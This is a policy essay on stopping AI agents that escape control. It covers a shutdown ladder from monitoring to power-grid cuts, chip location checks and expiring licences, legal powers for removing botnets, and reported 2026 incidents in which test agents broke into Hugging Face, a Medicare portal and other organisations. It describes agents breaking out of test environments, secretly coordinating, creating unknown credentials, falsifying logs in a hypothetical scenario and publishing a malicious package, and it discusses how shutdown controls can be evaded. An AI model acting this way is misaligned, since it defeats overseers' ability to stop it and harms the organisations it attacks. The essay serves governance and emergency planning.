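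### From monitoring to the power grid

The white paper arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder, which ends with the least precise and most costly one.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deploying company | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has passwords, access tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
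| Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Facility shutdown | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private firms must act, one missed connection can be enough for the agent, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
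| Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing abroad |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one won't stop it. Companies are experimenting with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning, and the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would avoid the delay of waking an engineer at night, but it works only if the monitor notices the problem, and only on machines that OpenAI controls.

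Colgan and colleagues think cutting grid power becomes relevant when the earlier steps have failed. That could happen because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because the people in charge don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that companies' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so slow agreement seems likely even without any deception.

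The same system could cause several of these four failures. If it can falsify its monitoring, it can also delay agreement about whether anything is wrong, and it may be able to deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown. Several failures at once could therefore be much more likely than if they were independent. Four independent failures, each with a 10% chance, would coincide once in 10,000 cases.

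### An agent in a colocation center

The white paper illustrates this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model for private use and fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation center, a building whose operator provides space, power, cooling and internet connections for many tenants' machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

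The firm can't rely on monitoring because the agent gives it false logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the model down either, because the model's licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware.

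That leaves the firm and the colocation operator. The firm could turn off its servers, but its own logs conflict with the victims' reports, and the "consulting fees" may look like revenue from a successful product. The operator could cut power to the firm's racks, which would probably be the best option. The circuit breakers for individual racks come after the building's batteries and generators, so opening them stops the machines even if the backup system works, and the other tenants stay online.

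However, the operator can't see what the machines are computing and, like a cloud company, would probably want a formal order before cutting off a customer. Colgan and colleagues also think going to court is the realistic option when private firms don't act voluntarily. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within a day, but someone must first show that the attacks come from these machines. If the agent routes its traffic through computers it has already hacked, collecting that evidence could take much longer than getting the order.

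Cutting the internet connection from outside would be harder. A large colocation center may connect to dozens of carriers, and officials would have to reach every one that served the tenant. The operator could disconnect the tenant's cables inside the building much more easily, but this again requires the operator's cooperation.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, sounds more optimistic. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, he says that stopping AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy" and might just mean pulling a plug or blocking internet access. The physical act is probably that easy if someone knows which plug to pull and is willing to pull it. The white paper is about cases in which one of those conditions doesn't hold. It excludes agents that can quickly move to other machines, against which a power cut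 is unlikely to work at all.

### Finding the building

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so many more sites could host a dangerous system than could have produced it, and most of those sites are smaller and less visible.

A single AI server uses far less electricity than a large data center. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* describes a Harvard study of 403 "hyperscale" data centers, which together used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 23 megawatts per site. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car and less than a twentieth of 1% of that average. Even some training is hard to see at this scale. BLOOM, an open-weight language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance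 of AI Compute*. That is 150 kilowatts, or less than 1% of the average site's demand.

Officials also lack a complete list of buildings. The Harvard team took two years to analyze its 403 sites. By the time it published, more than twice that many were operating and another 2,000 were planned or under development. "The industry is growing faster than anyone can track it," said the lead author, Gianluca Guidi. A government that can demand records should be able to work faster, but a list of hyperscale sites would still leave out smaller colocation centers and ordinary companies' server rooms.

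*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 tools for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. A tool is "currently deployable" if production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Tools that are plausible but have no working prototype "require R&D", and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the paper's ratings for the tools that could help find a system.

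| Tool | Rating | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Which customer used which chips, and for how long | Machines outside the cloud, and work divided among several companies |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | Whether a job looks like AI training | Jobs that someone has disguised |
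| Electricity monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Large, steady power use | What the computers are doing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Who controls an account, and its stated purpose | Customers who spread their work across companies or countries |
| Chip register | Near-term | Who should have each chip | What the chip is running |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | What is in the building on the day | Anything that changes between visits |

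Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Even so, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if AI training is a small share of a data center's work. If a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Distinguishing a dangerous agent from a harmless one should be even harder, because both run a trained model and can put similar demands on the hardware.

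Satellites can find large construction sites, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center, but neither shows what software is running inside. Aerial images can still correct what an owner has told the authorities. In September 2026, New Jersey fined a data center that powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant $1 million after a drone exposed 62 secretly installed gas generators (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*).

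In the colocation example, a chip register might list the servers under the name of a leasing company, and the building's power use would look normal. Investigators would probably do better to trace the attacks back through the victims' network logs and the bank accounts that received the "consulting fees". Once they had a suspect's name, they could use registers and billing records to find an address.

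### Who can cut the power

A large data center usually gets its electricity through its own substation, and the local utility can often disconnect it from a control room within minutes. But state-approved rules generally allow disconnection only for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, and they don't cover what a customer's computers are doing. A utility that cut the power because an official phoned could be sued by every tenant in the building.

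Regional grid operators, which balance supply and demand across many utilities, can order emergency cuts when electricity runs short. During a July 2026 heatwave, the US Energy Department issued an order that let Southwest Power Pool, whose grid stretches from Montana to Louisiana, force data centers off the grid (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). The department also told data centers on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In August, PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a permanent procedure for moving data centers onto backup power when supplies get dangerously low (Slashdot, *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*).

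These orders show that officials can get large customers off the grid quickly. But they are meant to save electricity for other people, and the data centers can keep computing on their own generators. The orders also depend on a power shortage, and an agent could attack hospitals when there isn't one.

A 2015 federal law may fit some attacks better. If the president declares a "grid security emergency", the Energy Secretary can order utilities to take emergency measures to protect the electricity system, including from a malicious cyberattack. The agent in the white paper's example breaks into utilities, so the government could try to use this power. Lawyers might argue about whether software can act maliciously when no human instigated the attack, and the law might not cover an agent that didn't attack the grid.

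### What backup power does to the order

When the grid supply fails, a data center's batteries take over at once and last long enough for its generators to start. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or two and have contracts for more. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers, using around 1,500 megawatts, to switch to their own power automatically. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

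If a utility disconnects a site that has 48 hours of backup fuel, an agent there could keep working for those 48 hours even if officials stopped every fuel delivery. That is enough time for GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out three typical attacks on AISI's hardened test network, one after another.

Generators that burn piped gas don't run out of fuel in two days, so officials would have to stop the gas supply as well. More AI sites are likely to have such generators because waiting for a grid connection is expensive. Scientific American cites an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million a year in revenue per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 500-megawatt site one year earlier would bring in another $5–6 billion. If the owner has kept its generators secret, as in New Jersey, the utility may not know that the site can keep running after it is disconnected.

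Disconnecting many large sites at once could also harm the grid. Supply and demand have to match continuously, so a sudden drop in demand leaves too much electricity on the system. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) describes an incident in which data centers dropped off PJM's grid and PJM had to reduce supply quickly. Mike Bryson, a senior PJM executive, said it didn't cause an emergency, but he worried about a sudden loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Three or more sites the size of Stargate's Abilene complex would reach that range. A government shutting down several such sites would therefore need the grid operator's help to do it in stages, which would give an agent more time.

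### New sites and running sites

A government has much more influence over a data center before it is connected to the grid, because the owner still needs that connection. Texas used this influence in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law covering new customers that need at least 75 megawatts. They must tell the utility about their backup generators. Those connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. In a shortage, the operator can require customers with enough backup power to use it or reduce their demand.

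The Texas law protects the grid and has nothing to do with dangerous AI, but it shows how a government can get both information and a working shutoff switch before a site opens. It would still miss many relevant sites. The average site in the Harvard study used less than a third of the law's 75-megawatt threshold, and a company running a stolen model on one server doesn't need a new grid connection.

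A connection rule would be more useful for stopping AI if it required a cut-off inside the building that also stops power from the batteries and generators. Many data centers already have an emergency power-off button so that firefighters can work safely. The rule could require the operator to test the cut-off regularly, keep someone on site who can use it, and have a separate control for each tenant. A manual control would be safer than one connected to the internet, which a hacker or the agent itself might reach.

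Refusing or delaying new grid connections can slow the growth of computing capacity, but it doesn't stop anything already running. It could also make later shutdowns harder by encouraging developers to build sites with their own power plants.

### Location checks and expiring licences

Some researchers want to put controls in the chips themselves, so that a government wouldn't need to reach the building.

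A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in Beijing. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because distance, a busy network or deliberate delay could have caused it.

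*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this check as near-term. It cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million in total over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could answer the challenges. The method is better at identifying the country a chip is in than the building, so it wouldn't give police an address, but it could help a government decide whether a system is within its jurisdiction.

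An expiring licence works like a prepaid meter. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control a piece of essential logic. They count down a usage allowance, and when it runs out, they stop the chip from working properly until it receives a new, digitally signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100. A milder design would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal when the licence expires.

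The authority can disable a chip remotely, whether to punish a violation or stop an emergency, by withholding its next licence. The chip then slows down or stops. An agent couldn't prevent this by cutting its internet connection, because the chip needs to receive a new licence to keep running normally. The delay depends on the length of the licence. With weekly licences, an agent would run for another three and a half days on average after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licences would shorten the delay considerably, but a brief failure of the licensing service could disable the chips that hospitals and banks rely on.

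The taxonomy rates licence-based off-switches as still requiring R&D. It gives remote disabling the same technical rating but calls it politically speculative. It rates a cloud company's power to suspend an account as currently deployable, and cloud companies already use this power widely. For chip-based metering, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work began in late 2026, the new chips would not be widespread until about 2032–2034, and the chips already in use would still lack the controls.

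### Objections from security and sovereignty

Nvidia, which would have to build many of these controls, opposes mandatory ones. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. Chinese regulators had questioned the company days earlier about alleged backdoors in one of its chips. Reber compared the kill switch to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encrypted telephones that gave the government a way to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off.

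Reber's argument is strong against a universal off-switch. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could keep forbidden chips running. An attacker who blocked the licensing service could threaten to stop every chip in the country, which is the kind of coercion the switch is supposed to prevent.

His argument is weaker against location checks, because a chip that only reports its location doesn't need an off-switch. In December 2025, Nvidia itself announced optional software that can help data center operators see where their chips are. Existing chips also depend on secret keys and on firmware signed by the manufacturer, so they already carry some security risk. Designers could let outsiders inspect the security circuits, or divide the signing key among several holders. These measures should reduce the risk of theft but wouldn't eliminate it.

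Owners who want to defeat the controls can also attack the chip physically, since they have it in their possession. According to the taxonomy, the H100's current protections don't guard the operation of the chip itself against physical attack. Signed firmware may be enough against a company that wants to avoid reporting rules. Well-funded criminals could extract a chip's secrets by measuring its power use, or make a licence check fail by disturbing its voltage. A hostile state could edit the circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, so it would more likely try to insert a flaw at the design stage or in the factory.

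The taxonomy therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, so that inspectors can catch it later, rather than chips that are impossible to break. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty between states that expect to inspect each other for years. It is less helpful in an emergency, when officials need to stop a chip immediately.

Foreign governments object that remote disabling would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, works with its members' consent and can't shut down their reactors remotely. One response is to require several governments, or a majority of them, to approve a shutdown. Nobody has designed such a system in detail, and voting would slow shutdowns. A government could avoid much of the dispute by applying the controls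 only to chips on its own territory, where it can also send an engineer to cut the power.

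## Stopping autonomous agents that have spread

Cutting a building's power stops the agents running there, but parts of an agent may survive elsewhere. An agent's weights, machines, accounts and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) often belong to different people. If a government removes only some of these resources, another copy of the agent may be able to use the rest.

In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the agents' parts spread within days across systems with different owners, none of whom could have removed them all. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran on OpenAI's hardware and small control programs ran on Hugging Face's servers. The agents also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of a third company, and they launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online.

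A state's options for stopping an agent depend on whom it can still reach. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, one order to the developer may be enough. Stopping the agent is harder when a customer runs its own copy, and harder still when copies run on the machines of victims who don't know about them. In the worst case, nobody can find an owner.

### While the developer still runs the model

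In the three best-documented incidents of 2026, the developer was running its own model. It could have stopped the agents at any time if it had known what they were doing.

| Incident | Who noticed first | What ended the intrusion | Time until the developer told the victim | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out, after many of their runs had ended | 9 days | Received a report from Hugging Face |
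| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in a later review | Apparently the end of the agent's task | 83 days | Took the portal offline, investigated and set up a taskforce |
| Three organizations, from April (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in a later review | The end of the runs; in one case the model stopped by itself | About three months or more for the earliest | Nothing that Anthropic reports |

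METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

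Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face removed the remaining access and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were running on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

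OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator access to it, and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of tests that began after testing resumed.

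OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the model-shutdown step of the ladder took another nine days. Within hours, staff had removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and had disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down every job using that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version of the model, which staff had overlooked because it was little used. OpenAI had physical and legal control of its models throughout, so a government trying to find every copy at an uncooperative company should expect to take longer.

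Stopping the agents also didn't remove the keys and code left over from their attack. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the same internal service. A shutdown order that covers a model but not the credentials its agents leave behind could fail in the same way.

The Medicare incident was much smaller but took longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system. The agent read non-public statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

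Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

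OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 88 days between the intrusion and the portal's closure. The closure prevented a repeat, but the agent had finished months earlier. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

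*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. The company halted its cyber tests the same day, found three break-ins by the next day and contacted the affected organizations on 27 July. It had reached two of them when it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The package registry's security system removed it after about an hour, which was the fastest intervention by an outsider in any of these cases.

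The state didn't stop the agents in any of the three incidents. It could hardly have done so, because the break-ins lasted hours or days and officials learned of them afterward, if at all. It also might not have been able to issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, since the bill excludes structured testing.

These incidents are probably a favorable sample. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and published what they found, which a criminal operator wouldn't do. The agents were also trying to complete tasks rather than keep themselves running, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself out. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a more capable swarm could form a persistent botnet, a network of hacked computers under remote control. Stopping one would be closer to existing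 police operations against botnets than to anything OpenAI did in July.

### When a deployer runs its own copy

A company that downloads an open-weight model, or licenses weights for private use, can run agents the model's developer can't switch off. The state then needs to reach the deployer or the company that hosts its machines. If it knows who they are, ordinary tools work reasonably well. A court can order the deployer to stop, police can seize its servers with a warrant, and a cloud company can suspend its account. The court's order should cover backups, credentials and any extra accounts the agent has opened, for the reasons the July shutdown made clear.

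Identifying the deployer may take most of the time needed to stop an agent. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it couldn't tell whether the attackers had tricked a hosted model into helping them or were running an open-weight model without restrictions. A government could have ordered the developer of a hosted model to close the attackers' account, but the developer of an open-weight model would have had no account to close. Officials would therefore not have known on 16 July where to send an order.

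OpenAI and Hugging Face already had the clues, but each held only some of them. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account that OpenAI was investigating. Once the companies shared what they had, they connected the clues within a day. A public body that collects such records from victims and developers could help make these connections sooner, even without the power to shut anything down.

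Removing open-weight models from everyone would also hinder people investigating attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

### Copies on victims' machines

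If an agent spreads to hacked computers, the owners are victims who may not know that anything is wrong. Ordering each owner to delete the agent would be slow. The US government faced this problem with botnets long before AI agents existed, and courts have gradually allowed it to act on the infected machines directly.

Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011, the Justice Department filed suit in Connecticut against 13 unnamed operators and obtained warrants to seize five control servers and 29 internet domain names. A judge issued a temporary restraining order that let the government run a substitute server. When an infected American computer contacted it for instructions, the server sent a command for the malicious program to stop. Daily contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000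 to under 100,000 in little more than a week.

The stop command didn't delete Coreflood, which started again whenever the computer restarted. The FBI later removed the program from about 19,000 computers, but only after their owners had agreed in writing.

The FBI no longer always needs consent. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure used to generally let judges authorize searches only within their own districts. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to issue a warrant for remote access to computers outside their district if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are, or if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in five or more of the country's 94 judicial districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but they can do so afterward.

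The FBI used this power in April 2021, after hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and installed web shells, small programs that let them return later. Microsoft had published fixes on 2 March, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells weeks later. A judge in Texas let the FBI copy the programs as evidence and then delete them. The warrant covered specific files, so agents didn't repair the underlying flaws or look for other malicious software, and servers whose owners did nothing could be hacked again.

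In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spying software used by hackers linked to the Chinese government, from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found that PlugX would delete itself if it received the right command from a control address they had taken over. The FBI first tested that the command didn't affect anything else on the computer. The FBI needed nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, because each one lasted only a short time and infected computers had to be online to receive the command.

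These operations are a good legal precedent for removing an agent without the computer owner's consent, but they worked partly because of how the malicious software was built. Investigators knew exactly what to delete, and Coreflood and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled their server. An AI agent could ignore a stop command, rename its files or leave different programs on each machine. Investigators would then have to examine the machines one by one, and a judge might be less willing to approve a broad warrant.

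The best models are too large for most hacked laptops to run, even when compressed, which would help investigators. These laptops could only run small control programs that take instructions from a model elsewhere, as Hugging Face's servers did in July. Finding and stopping that model would leave the programs without instructions. Complete copies would mostly be on clusters run by companies and universities, and there are few enough of these for officials to call. But smaller models keep improving, so this advantage may not last.

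The warrant rule is harder to apply when no human meant any harm. Rule 41's second situation requires an investigation under the federal computer crime law, whose damage offences apply only if a person acted knowingly or intentionally. An accident like OpenAI's may not qualify, and Australia's government is still considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke Australian law. A judge could probably issue a warrant while investigators still suspected a human attacker, but renewing it would be harder once they had ruled one out. Congress could fix this by allowing warrants based on the damage, whatever its cause.

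The Justice Department treats deletion as a form of seizure, which the rule allows. Courts have had few chances to test that reading, because owners rarely object to losing malicious software. An owner would be more likely to sue if the government deleted part of a working cluster by mistake. When the 2016 change was pending, Senator Ron Wyden objected that one judge could let the government hack thousands or millions of computers, most of them belonging to victims. Operations since then have been much narrower than he feared, but an agent that kept changing would push the FBI to ask for wider access.

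A warrant also doesn't authorize the FBI to clean machines abroad. France and other countries removed PlugX themselves, under their own laws. If one country declined to take part, copies there could survive and spread again.

### Code that nobody owns

Some software has no owner a government could send an order to. The main American case is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which a federal appeals court in New Orleans decided in November 2024. It concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it. North Korean hackers had used the service to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and six users sued.

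Tornado Cash works mainly through smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them cryptocurrency. In 2020, its developers made many of these programs immutable, with more than 1,000 volunteers taking part. After that, nobody could change them, delete them or stop anyone from using them.

The Treasury relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The court held that the immutable contracts aren't property because nobody can own them. An owner must be able to exclude others, and even the developers couldn't do that. The court also rejected the Treasury's arguments that the programs were contracts in the legal sense or a service. It acknowledged the danger of uncontrollable technology but said updating the law was up to Congress. The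 Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The court interpreted a single sanctions law, and its rulings bind federal courts in only three states. It didn't consider whether police could seize a server or whether a judge could order a company to cut off an agent, so the decision doesn't establish that autonomous software is beyond the law's reach. The people behind the code could also still be prosecuted. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the Tornado Cash developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it couldn't agree on two more serious charges.

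Each copy of an AI agent also depends on the owner of the machine it runs on, which supplies its accelerators and electricity. An immutable contract is less dependent on any one owner, because thousands of computers hold the same blockchain and the contract survives even if most of them shut down. A machine's owner can exclude an agent even if nobody owns the agent itself, so the state should usually direct its order to that owner.

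*Van Loon* matters more for sanctions against an agent itself. If no foreign country or person has an interest in the agent, the Treasury would have little to block under the same law. An agent could also put money or instructions into an immutable contract, which the court's reasoning would protect from sanctions. Civil forfeiture might work in some of these cases because it lets the government sue property without first finding the owner. In 2020, for example, the Justice Department filed a case against 280 cryptocurrency accounts that it linked to North Korean hackers. Even with a court order, though, the government would still need a wallet's secret key or a company that could freeze the funds.

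### Labels for agents and duties for companies

Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to make agents easier to trace and stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that an agent would show to the websites and people it deals with. An identifier could name the operator and give an emergency contact. A website could then report a misbehaving agent to someone who can stop it, and could refuse agents that have no identifier.

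An agent that breaks other rules may also break a rule requiring it to carry an identifier. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, and could have used other people's identifiers too. An identifier that the operator's network attaches to all outgoing traffic would be harder for an agent to drop than one it presents itself. Even a network-attached identifier might have misled Hugging Face, because some of the July traffic passed through third parties. Identifiers seem most useful for accidents at well-run companies and least useful against criminals.

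**Operator registration.** A state could require anyone who runs agents with dangerous capabilities to register, name a person who can be reached at any hour and keep a tested way of stopping every copy. The Medicare case shows that the state needs a reachable contact too, since OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox, where it sat for a day and a half. Criminals wouldn't register, but police could then act against an unregistered operator without first proving that it had attacked anyone. The rule would need a high capability threshold to avoid covering every small business that lets an agent answer its email.

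Governments could require cloud companies and other hosts to verify their customers, keep records, and suspend an account quickly after a credible warning. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A check at sign-up would not catch an agent that uses a verified customer's account, as in the Brown white paper's colocation example, so the duty to respond to warnings is probably more important. The package registry in Anthropic's case acted quickly without waiting for an order, which suggests that other hosts could too, although 15 systems had already run the package by then.

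Fast suspension can also harm legitimate users. A competitor could send a false warning, and a host that fears liability might cut off a hospital's legitimate agent. The law could protect a host that suspends an account in good faith for a day or two, and require it to restore service after that unless a court or regulator confirms the suspension.

**Payment firms.** Agents that rent computing need money, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges already have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. A 2025 US law also requires issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, to be able to freeze them under a lawful order. In the incident with the malicious package, Claude tried and failed several times to get money for a phone number it needed, then found a free email provider that made the number unnecessary. Payment controls can therefore slow an agent down,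 but not when it uses free services or stolen computing.

Chan's identifiers and the payment controls would work better if officials learned of incidents sooner. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had reported a later hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but OpenAI acted voluntarily and under intense scrutiny. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

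### Deciding when it is an emergency

The central advice in RAND's 2025 report on loss of control was to detect it early. The report warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources and protect whistleblowers, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures.

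The incidents of the following year mostly support this advice. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June, but no rule required them to stop the test. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing, so better reporting by developers would have helped them more than better emergency powers. But RAND's proposals don't settle who would order a shutdown or how officials would reach copies outside the developer's control.

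How loss of control is defined will affect how often a government declares an emergency. RAND defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous system, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A United Nations scientific panel uses a broader definition, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which covers any system that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet the panel's definition, because OpenAI didn't know for days that it had anything to stop. It is much more debatable whether the attack was potentially catastrophic, as RAND's definition requires. Neither definition clearly covers a case that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. A developer should report such a case, but it doesn't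 call for an emergency shutdown.

Governments have started to mention the problem in their laws and plans. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior national security officials during an AI crisis. But The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that no federal plan sets out what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, even though California and New York have passed reporting laws.

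Even a good plan may come too late for some agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". In the first kind, a government might accept the damage from disconnecting data centers or cleaning thousands of machines. For the second, the paper recommends investing in advance to make society's systems harder for an AI to attack. Australia took a small step of this kind after the Medicare breach. The responsible minister asked for the statistics to be moved from the old portal to a better protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

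## Keeping a removed capability from returning

A government that has switched off a dangerous model, deleted the copies it could find and sealed the cluster may face the same capability again a few years later. The owner or a competitor can obtain new chips, and someone may have kept a copy of the weights. Training methods also keep improving, so a cluster too small to train such a model today may eventually be enough to train an equally capable one from scratch.

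### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

Some of the best measurements of how banned computing returns come from Bitcoin mining, in which specialized machines compete to solve numerical puzzles for new bitcoins. Chinese authorities closed mines across the country in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, could follow the effects because it was already estimating each country's share of the network's computing power.

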